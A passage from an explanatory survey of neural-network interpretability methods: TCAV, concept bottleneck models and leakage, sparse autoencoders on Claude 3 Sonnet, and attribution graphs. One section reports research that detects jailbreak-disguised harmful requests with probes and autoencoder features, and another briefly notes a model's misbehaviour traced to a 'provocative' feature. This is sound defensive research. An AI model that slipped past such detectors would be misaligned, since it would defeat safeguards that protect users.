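*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou et al., 2026) applied integrated gradients and SHAP to a network that diagnoses faults in a simulated chemical plant from 53 measurements and control settings. In most cases the two methods picked out the same variables. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water varied, for example, both picked out the reactor temperature, the cooling water's outlet temperature and the cooling valve setting.

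Integrated gradients and SHAP gave different results for four of the 20 faults. When the mixture of incoming chemicals varied, integrated gradients gave more weight to the reactor's cooling system, while SHAP gave more weight to the compressor's power use and the temperature of the cooling water leaving another part of the plant. The variables SHAP highlighted had moved further from their normal values, and Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP's results may be more informative and closer to the root cause.

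That may make SHAP more useful to an engineer repairing the plant, but not more faithful to the network. The known fault shows where the plant went wrong, not which measurements the network used to detect the fault. A network can correctly diagnose a fault from a side effect, such as the control system's response, and a faithful attribution would then point to the side effect.

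## Testing for named concepts: TCAV and concept bottleneck models

A user of an image classifier may want to know whether it recognises zebras by their stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method that can test this directly on a trained network. The user defines the concept, in this case stripes, by supplying examples of it.

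### From photographs to a score

The user collects photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs. Stripes don't have to be one of the network's classes, and about 30 examples are sometimes enough. TCAV runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer and fits a linear classifier (a probe) to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

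For each zebra photograph $x$, TCAV then calculates how the zebra score $h$ changes when the layer's activation $f(x)$ moves slightly in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Suppose the layer has only two units, $v$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the gradient is $(2, -1)$. Then $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. A small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score, so this photograph counts as positive. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs are positive, the TCAV score is

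$$\frac{80}{100} = 0.8$$

The score ignores the size of the effect. Eighty tiny increases and twenty large decreases would also give 0.8.

Any two sets of photographs produce some direction, even if both are random, so a single score of 0.8 proves little. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same concept examples and a new random set each time. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5. For instance, if 20 runs have an average of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.12,

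$$t = \frac{0.78 - 0.5}{0.12/\sqrt{20}} \approx 10.4$$

The test requires a $t$ of about 2.4 here because Kim and colleagues halve the usual 5% threshold. An average of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives $t \approx 0.7$ and fails. Over 500 runs, the same average and standard deviation give $t \approx 3.7$ and pass, so passing shows that the effect is consistent but not necessarily large.

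A stricter test compares the score for "striped" with the scores of random concepts, which are built from random photographs instead of striped ones. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses the average score of these random concepts as the baseline. If they average 0.6 for some class and layer, a score of 0.6 for "striped" is no evidence that stripes matter to that class.

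### Captions and eye disease

Some of the first results on ImageNet classifiers were reassuring, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines. Others revealed biases, such as the importance of "female" for aprons. "Dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer, but the score failed the significance test.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on a concept they could measure independently. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, varying how reliably the captions matched the pictures. They then measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing its accuracy on photographs without captions. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed this measure. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps identified the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time, which is close to chance.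 Nobody tested how well people interpret TCAV scores, so the experiment is better evidence of the scores' accuracy than of their usefulness.

The medical test case was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors base the grade on signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors associate with that grade and low for a sign they don't use.

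The results for grade 1 departed from medical practice. Microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did another type of lesion, HMA, which indicates a higher grade. Consistent with this, the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for grade 1. TCAV is therefore a plausible source of ideas for repairs, but Kim and colleagues didn't try this one.

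### The choice of examples

The TCAV score can vary with the choice of random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the concept vector is inversely proportional to the number of random examples. The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling much earlier. If $S(x)$ is close to zero for some photographs, a tiny change in the vector can change its sign. A user might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores.

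Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute that advice, because each run then has fewer examples and a noisier vector. They use all the examples for one vector and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded vote:

$$\text{vote}(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right)$$

Here $\tau(x)$ is the standard deviation of $S(x)$ across different samples of examples, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A photograph with $S = 0.1\tau$ gets a vote of 0.54 and one with $S = -0.1\tau$ gets 0.46, where the original method would count 1 and 0. If the noise is normally distributed, a less steep version of the vote has the same average as the several-run method and about a third less variance. Either way, a single run is unreliable for a borderline concept.

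Adding more random photographs doesn't help if they contrast poorly with the concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma and looked for 12 signs that dermatologists use. With random images as the contrast, the linear classifiers for these signs were only 50% to 65% accurate, so the vectors represented very little. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. Classifiers for photographic artefacts, such as rulers and dark corners, reached 80% to 90%.

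TCAV results can also depend on which layer is tested. In a network trained on drawings of coloured shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although both layers clearly represented it. Across six ImageNet classes and 16 concepts, at least a quarter of the layers gave a different result from the rest in 14% of cases. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, and they recommend testing several layers.

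### Correlated concepts

TCAV can give misleading scores when concepts occur together. Nicolson and colleagues made a set of drawings in which triangles could be any colour but only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV correctly gave high scores to "striped" and "triangle", but it also gave a high score to "red". In a second set, where colour and shape were independent, "red" didn't get a high score.

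The network labelled every striped triangle in the test images correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use colour. This isn't quite conclusive, because red was a reliable sign of a triangle and the network may have used it as an extra clue. But the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had become more similar, which is enough to explain the score. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the same weakness, that a concept's score includes contributions from correlated concepts.

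The same doubt applies to the retinopathy result. If the two kinds of lesion often appear in the same eye, the high score for HMA may partly reflect microaneurysms. Settling this would require changing one concept inside the network without changing the other, which TCAV doesn't do.

### Predicting the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model is designed to allow that change. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and trained each unit to predict its concept. The later layers receive only these predictions. If $g$ maps an image $x$ to concept predictions and $f$ maps those predictions to a label, the output is $f(g(x))$.

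There are several ways to train the two parts. In the independent version, $f$ learns from the true concept labels. In the sequential version, $g$ learns first and $f$ learns from its predictions. The joint version trains both at once by minimising

$$L_y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_j\big(g_j(x), c_j\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $c_j$ is the correct value of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

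Koh and colleagues tested all three on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. The X-ray task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The bird task was to pick one of 200 species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% |
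| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 76.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 80.1% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the X-rays, where the sequential version did about as well with a quarter of the data as the ordinary network with all of it. On the birds, the joint version was about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the other versions were further behind.

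The bottleneck models also represented the concepts better. Linear probes on the ordinary bird network got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. This is a problem for TCAV, which has to find concepts in networks that weren't trained to represent them.

In another experiment, Koh and colleagues trained the models on images in which each species had its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48%. The bottleneck reduced the reliance on backgrounds but didn't remove it. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the concept units were trained on it against many backgrounds.

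### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct the model's bone-spur value and see how the predicted grade changes. The result shows what the model would have predicted if it had not detected a bone spur, but not what would happen to a patient's knee without one.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the bird task also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes, perhaps because the program chose the groups at random. The independent models benefited most, since their second part had learned from true concept values.

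The bird simulation was optimistic because it assumed that people never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, but they say showing this would take more careful human studies.

Replacing concepts with their true values can also make predictions worse. It slightly increased the error in a joint knee model with $\lambda = 0.01$, which gave the concepts very little weight.

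### Leakage

One likely reason is that concept units can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Suppose two bird species both have black wings. The correct value of "black wings" is 1 for both, but the network may learn to output 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for the other. The final layer can then use this difference to separate the species, even though it has nothing to do with wing colour. Correcting both values to 1 removes the difference.

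This is called leakage. If $C$ is the true concept, $\hat C$ is the network's version and $Y$ is the label, the concept leaks information about the label when

$$I(\hat C; Y) > I(C; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the accuracy in excess of what the best possible use of the true concepts would achieve. If that limit is 80% and a model scores 85%, the leakage is five points.

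*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency maps on the same knee and bird data and found early signs that a unit could predict a concept accurately without relying only on the part of the image that shows it. Saliency maps can be misleading, so a test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) is more convincing. The test shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or its class, so a model that still classifies well must be getting information about the class through a leak.

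### Attempts to fix the bottleneck

Some designs accept leakage in return for accuracy. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, which leaves room for information that the concept labels lack. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that this may make them less interpretable than the original design. Measurements in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), based on one training run per model, point the same way:

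| Model | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic embeddings | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model in the last row predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. It has almost no leakage only because it has no real bottleneck, so its low leakage is not a success.

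Other designs model relationships between concepts. Barez and colleagues describe models that learn a graph of dependencies between them instead of treating them as independent. The model proposed in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, which includes dependencies, showed no sign of leakage in the shuffling test, though such links might be expected to add leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that restricting which concepts can affect one another and the label reduces leakage. Both results come from the papers that proposed the designs, so independent tests would be useful.

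The cost of labels is another obstacle. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* reports that TCAV and bottleneck models remain underused in the field because pathologists' concept labels are expensive and experts often disagree about them. "Label-free" bottlenecks avoid this cost by using a language model to propose the concepts and a model trained on images and text to score them. However, a label-free bottleneck leaked strongly in the shuffling test. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, adds that these models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks and need concepts that people can put into words.

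Espinosa Zarlenga mainly argues that some leakage is harmless and even necessary, because a list of concepts is rarely complete. An independent bottleneck with only 22 bird concepts classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3% and predicted the named concepts almost as well as the independent bottleneck did. Correcting concepts had little effect on some leaky models of this kind, but it worked once training included an extra penalty for labels the model got wrong when all the concepts were set to their true values.

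The hybrid also used the concepts in much the same way as the independent bottleneck. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for each species. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts shared 4.5, while a hybrid without the extra penalty shared only 2.0 with the independent bottleneck.

This is a good case against treating every leak as a failure. But the unlabelled units are a serious gap for debugging, because they raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points and could encode a shortcut, such as the background, without affecting any named concept. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a problem of neural networks in general. Steerling-8B, the language model with a concept module and an unlabelled remainder, involves a similar compromise.

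### Starting from a unit

TCAV and bottleneck models start from a concept the user has chosen. Network dissection, a 2017 method for interpreting trained networks, starts from a unit and finds the concept that matches it best. It needs images in which people have marked the pixels belonging to each of many concepts, such as "dog" or "wheel".

For each image, a program enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and keeps the places where the activation is unusually high. Over the whole collection, it compares these places $M$ with the pixels $L_c$ marked for concept $c$:

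$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|M \cap L_c|}{|M \cup L_c|}$$

If the unit is highly active over 200 pixels, "dog" covers 300, and the two regions share 100, the overlap is $100/400 = 0.25$. The program repeats this for every concept and labels the unit with the concept that overlaps most.

Like feature visualisation, this shows what a unit responds to but not whether the network's answers depend on it. A single label can also leave out much of what a unit responds to. For example, the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars might be labelled only "cat".

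Neither concept bottleneck models nor TCAV can find a concept that the user hasn't specified. Barez and colleagues therefore favour methods that discover concepts without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, when the possible faults are unknown.

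## Discovering concepts without labels: sparse autoencoders

Many neurons, like the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked at 50 random neurons in a large language model and found that they were typically polysemantic. A single label for such a neuron is incomplete, and a developer who switches the neuron off to remove one concept may damage others.

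Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by looking for directions in the activations instead of individual neurons. Researchers don't have to name the concepts beforehand, but they still have to work out what each direction stands for.

### More features than dimensions

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent cats, cars and clocks. It can point the three features 120 degrees apart:

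$$d_{\text{cat}} = (0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_{\text{car}} = (0.5,\ -0.87), \qquad d_{\text{clock}} = (-1,\ 0)$$

A cat and a car both raise the first neuron by 0.5, so someone who looks only at that neuron can't tell them apart. The directions separate them. For a cat alone, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves only the cat.

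This works well only if the features rarely occur together. When a cat and a car appear together, the activation is $(1, 0)$ and the reading for each drops to 0.5. When all three features appear, the activation is zero, the same as if none were present. But if each feature independently appears in one input in 1,000, two or more coincide in only about three inputs in a million, so the network can represent a third feature while rarely distorting the readings. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, which interfere with each other much less.

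Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons for every feature. Methods like sparse autoencoders can find readable features even without superposition, so their success does not prove the hypothesis.

### Encoder, dictionary and decoder

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f_i$, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each one by that feature's direction $d_i$, which it looks up in a learned dictionary, and adds up the results:

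$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

Here $w_i$, $b_i$ and $c$ are also learned, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of $x$. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$, without reducing the number of active features.

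The two-neuron layer is small enough to decompose by hand. Take a cat of strength 4, which gives $x = (2,\ 3.46)$. Let the encoder's weights equal the three directions, with $b_i = -0.5$, $c = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. Then

$$f_{\text{cat}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 3 - 0.5) = 3.5$$

$$f_{\text{car}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 3 - 0.5) = 0, \qquad f_{\text{clock}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2 - 0.5) = 0$$

The reconstruction is $3.5 \, d_{\text{cat}} \approx (1.75,\ 3.03)$. The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 3.5, for a loss of 3.75.

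Two other decompositions would reproduce $x$ exactly. One is a cat of strength 4, with a loss of 4. The other is a cat of strength 5 plus a car and a clock of strength 1 each, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Its loss is 7, so the penalty rules out this needlessly complicated answer. But the penalty also makes the loss lower at 3.5 than at the correct strength of 4. This systematic understatement is called shrinkage.

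Newer variants were designed to reduce shrinkage. A top-$k$ autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations. With $k = 1$ and no $b_i$, it would keep the 4 and reconstruct the example exactly. Barez and colleagues report that values of $k$ between 32 and 150 are common. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each feature and leaves any activation above it unchanged.

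In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance, so gradient descent has to learn the encoder and the dictionary together from the model's activations on a large body of text.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

By late 2023, Anthropic's researchers had extracted readable features from a one-layer language model. It was unclear whether the method would work on a model in practical use. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time.

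*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. "Dead" features, which were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, made up about 2% of the smallest autoencoder and 65% of the largest, leaving the largest with about 12 million working features.

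The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A developer who searches the features for the cause of a fault could miss it if it lies in the unexplained variance.

To label a feature, the researchers read the passages that activated it most. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). Nearly all the strong activations matched the label, while some weaker ones came from text about other monuments and tourist attractions. The feature also responded to the bridge in other languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

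Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so Templeton and colleagues also tested automatic labels. Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the explanations to predict activations on new text. On average, its predictions were significantly better for the features than for the neurons. These checks mostly show that a feature's label fits the text when the feature is active. The team had more trouble measuring whether a feature is active whenever its concept appears.

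### Steering the bridge

None of this shows that the model uses the feature. To test that, the researchers set its activation to a chosen value $\alpha$ while the model was running, and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The edited activation is

$$x' = \hat x + (\alpha - f_i)\, d_i + (x - \hat x) = x + (\alpha - f_i)\, d_i$$

The reconstruction cancels out, so the activation changes only along the feature's direction. Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge feature was set to ten times its normal maximum.

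A feature for errors in code was more useful for debugging. It responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme but not to the same typo in ordinary English. It also responded to division by zero and other mistakes. When the researchers increased the feature's activation on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they decreased it on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

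These values lie far outside the normal range. A gentler experiment set features to zero, one at a time, while the model completed a sentence about how John felt after saying he wanted to be alone. The two features whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" represented wanting to be alone and sadness. This is better evidence of how the model ordinarily behaves, but it covers only one sentence.

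Many concepts had no feature of their own. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion working features. They thought finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude took, unless the methods became far more efficient.

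### Dictionaries that change

A larger dictionary adds concepts missing from a smaller one, but it also splits some existing features into several, which is known as feature splitting. The 1-million-feature dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million one had two, and the 34-million one had eleven. Splitting can be helpful, for instance when a feature for "bank" divides into one for finance and one for rivers. But it means that the number of concepts depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

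Absorption is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may stay silent on "short" because a separate feature for that word has taken over its job. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and the activation contains one unit of each. Using both costs 2, but a single feature that points along their sum costs only

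$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$$

and reconstructs the activation equally well. The label "starts with S" still looks right on every passage that activates the feature, so a user who checks only those passages won't notice the exceptions.

The dictionary also depends on chance. If researchers train two autoencoders on the same data from different random starts, often fewer than half of the features match, according to Barez and colleagues. Common, clear-cut features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. This is a problem for debugging because the cause of an unusual fault may well be a rare feature. The variation also makes it hard to argue that the autoencoder has found *the* concepts the model uses. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a dictionary as one valid approximation among several.

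### Comparisons with simpler methods

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful, so researchers began comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether various methods could detect a given concept in text and steer a model towards it.

The detection test measures how often a method gives a passage containing the concept a higher score than a passage without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and sparse autoencoders achieved 0.695. A much simpler method, which subtracts the average activation on passages without the concept from the average on passages with it, achieved 0.942.

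For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, whether it followed the instruction and whether it included the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.165, the difference in averages scored 0.239, and asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894.

Part of the problem was the choice of features. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature for each concept, instead of relying on existing descriptions, the autoencoders' detection score rose to 0.917. They acknowledged that poor descriptions may have held the autoencoders back. This comparison is fairer because the difference in averages also uses labelled examples, and that simpler method still scored slightly higher.

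In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a harder detection task. They wanted to recognise harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, even when the user disguised them with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round the model's safeguards. They expected a classifier based on a few readable features to work better on new jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

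Instead, a linear probe on the raw activations scored above 0.999 on new kinds of prompts, using the same measure as before. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data well. Classifiers with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Some relevant information was missing from the features. Probes that saw only the autoencoder's reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than probes that saw the original activations. Smith and colleagues decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing these results and other groups' failures. They still considered the method useful for exploring mysterious behaviour.

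### Replies

Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the probing experiment had tested. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalize better to new data. A dataset's definition of "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, which would give a probe trained on that definition an obvious advantage. This is a reasonable objection to using the experiment to judge the dictionary's quality, but it matters less if the goal is only to detect harmful requests, for which the probe is the better tool.

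Marks was happy to treat sparse autoencoders as "fancy clustering" with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. He saw more promise in using them where nobody has the data to isolate an unwanted concept. He and his colleagues had earlier removed the influence of gender from a classifier of people's professions by switching off features that looked related to gender, without using any gender labels. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, which made the task a less convincing test.

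In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied to the steering results. They labelled features by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. With these changes, the autoencoders did about as well on several forums as the published result for LoRA, a form of extra training that needs relatively little compute. They still did worse than prompting.

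The improvement is real, but Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, after filtering for features with a strong effect on the output. Removing that filter made only a modest difference. Their result shows that a well-labelled feature can steer a model effectively, but not that the dictionary will contain such a feature for whatever concept a developer needs.

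### The method in 2026

Developers can try the method without training their own autoencoders. Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 provide trained ones for Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, and Llama Scope provides them for Llama 3.1 8B. The website Neuronpedia lets users browse features and their labels. Wu and colleagues' results are a reason to check those labels before relying on them, since language models generated many of them after seeing only a sample of the text that activates each feature.

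Research on applications has continued despite the disappointing comparisons. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, cites new work on filtering training data, searching for documents and steering refusals. However, Barez and colleagues suggest that probes and other supervised methods may be more reliable when the concept is already known.

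Debugging is a more natural use, because the developer often doesn't know what to look for. The OpenAI researchers who traced a model's misbehaviour to a "provocative" feature had no reason to train a probe for provocativeness beforehand. They also didn't need a complete or unique dictionary, because one of the two million features led to an explanation they could test by steering.

Smith and colleagues similarly used a sparse autoencoder to find a flaw in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could have learned to rely on punctuation. They cleaned the data before comparing the methods, so the probe also benefited from this discovery.

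This may not have needed an autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple baselines were similarly good at exposing accidental patterns and poor-quality data. One baseline was to read the passages that most strongly activate an ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues thought they could plausibly have found the question marks another way, given more time.

Another approach changes the language model to suit the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2026 that trains the two together and pushes the dictionary's directions towards being perpendicular, so that each activation has only one possible decomposition. This addresses the cause of the instability and makes the method partly intrinsic. But the resulting features describe the altered model, so they may not explain a fault in the original.

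Even a perfect dictionary for one layer would show which features are active but not how the model computed them. To trace the computation in an MLP, researchers usually use transcoders, which predict the MLP's output from its input through a similar set of sparse features.

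## Graphs of internal computation: attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An attribution graph traces how features such as "Texas" may have led a language model to an answer such as "Austin". Its nodes are the features active on one prompt, and its edges are estimates of how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. In 2025 Anthropic published such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight production model.

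### Earlier graphs and circuits

Summit, an earlier tool (Hohman et al., 2019), draws a similar graph for each class that the image classifier InceptionV1 recognises. It finds the channels that are most active across many photographs of the class, and links channels in neighbouring layers when one often supplies much of the other's input. The graph for "tench", a freshwater fish, includes channels for hands and fingers, because many of the photographs show an angler holding the fish. This suggests that the model may use hands as a shortcut for recognising tench, but it doesn't prove that they affect its answer.

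Co-activation graphs are even weaker evidence because they link two units whose activations are correlated across a dataset. A unit for water and a unit for boats will often be active together even if neither influences the other.

To find causes, researchers switch parts of the network off. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that accounts for some behaviour, such as choosing "are" instead of "is" after "The parents". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, test a circuit by setting everything outside it to its average activation. If $m$ is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", the circuit's faithfulness is

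$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every component is at its average. Suppose the full model prefers "are" by 5, the fully ablated one by 1 and the circuit alone by 4.6. Then $F = 3.6/4 = 0.9$. The reverse test ablates only the circuit and checks that the preference disappears.

Finding the circuit takes many such tests. Activation patching tests a whole component, while path patching replaces only what one component sends to another. The program ACDC works backwards from the output, patching each connection in a separate run of the model and deleting those that make little difference. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection from two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

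Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that small circuits are rarely both necessary and sufficient for it. A circuit's nodes are usually entire attention heads or MLPs, which may perform many unrelated functions.

### A readable stand-in for the model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built graphs from smaller parts that people could label. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all of a model's MLPs with sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

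$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \sum_i a_{k,i} \, d_{k,i}^{\,\ell}$$

where $a_{k,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $k$, and $d_{k,i}^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that the feature writes at layer $\ell$. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Replacing the MLPs with these reconstructions gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so for each prompt the researchers add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction at every layer and position. The graph shows these corrections as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones and no interpretation.

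Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention patterns fixed at the values recorded from the original model. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text, and its pattern is the set of weights that determine how much it copies from each. They treat the factors that rescale the residual stream as constants too. With both fixed, the effect of one feature on the input to another is linear.

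The corrected model's output on that prompt matches the original's exactly. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

### Edges, pruning and grouping

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a weight, and the target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

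The weight $w_{s \to t}$ measures how well the vectors that $s$ writes, after passing through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, match the vector that $t$ reads.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A "say a capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node contributes −0.2. The total is 3, which exceeds the "say Austin" feature's threshold of 1.5. Without "Texas", the total would be 1 and "say Austin" would be inactive. An experiment on the real model can test this prediction from the graph.

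Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, a program takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If "Dallas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", that path has a strength of 0.2. With the scaled edges in a matrix $A$, the sum over paths of every length is

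$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500, though a pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes.

The researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt about the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged the three. They tried automatic grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. The simple diagrams in Anthropic's papers are therefore partly the researchers' interpretation.

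### The capital of the state containing Dallas

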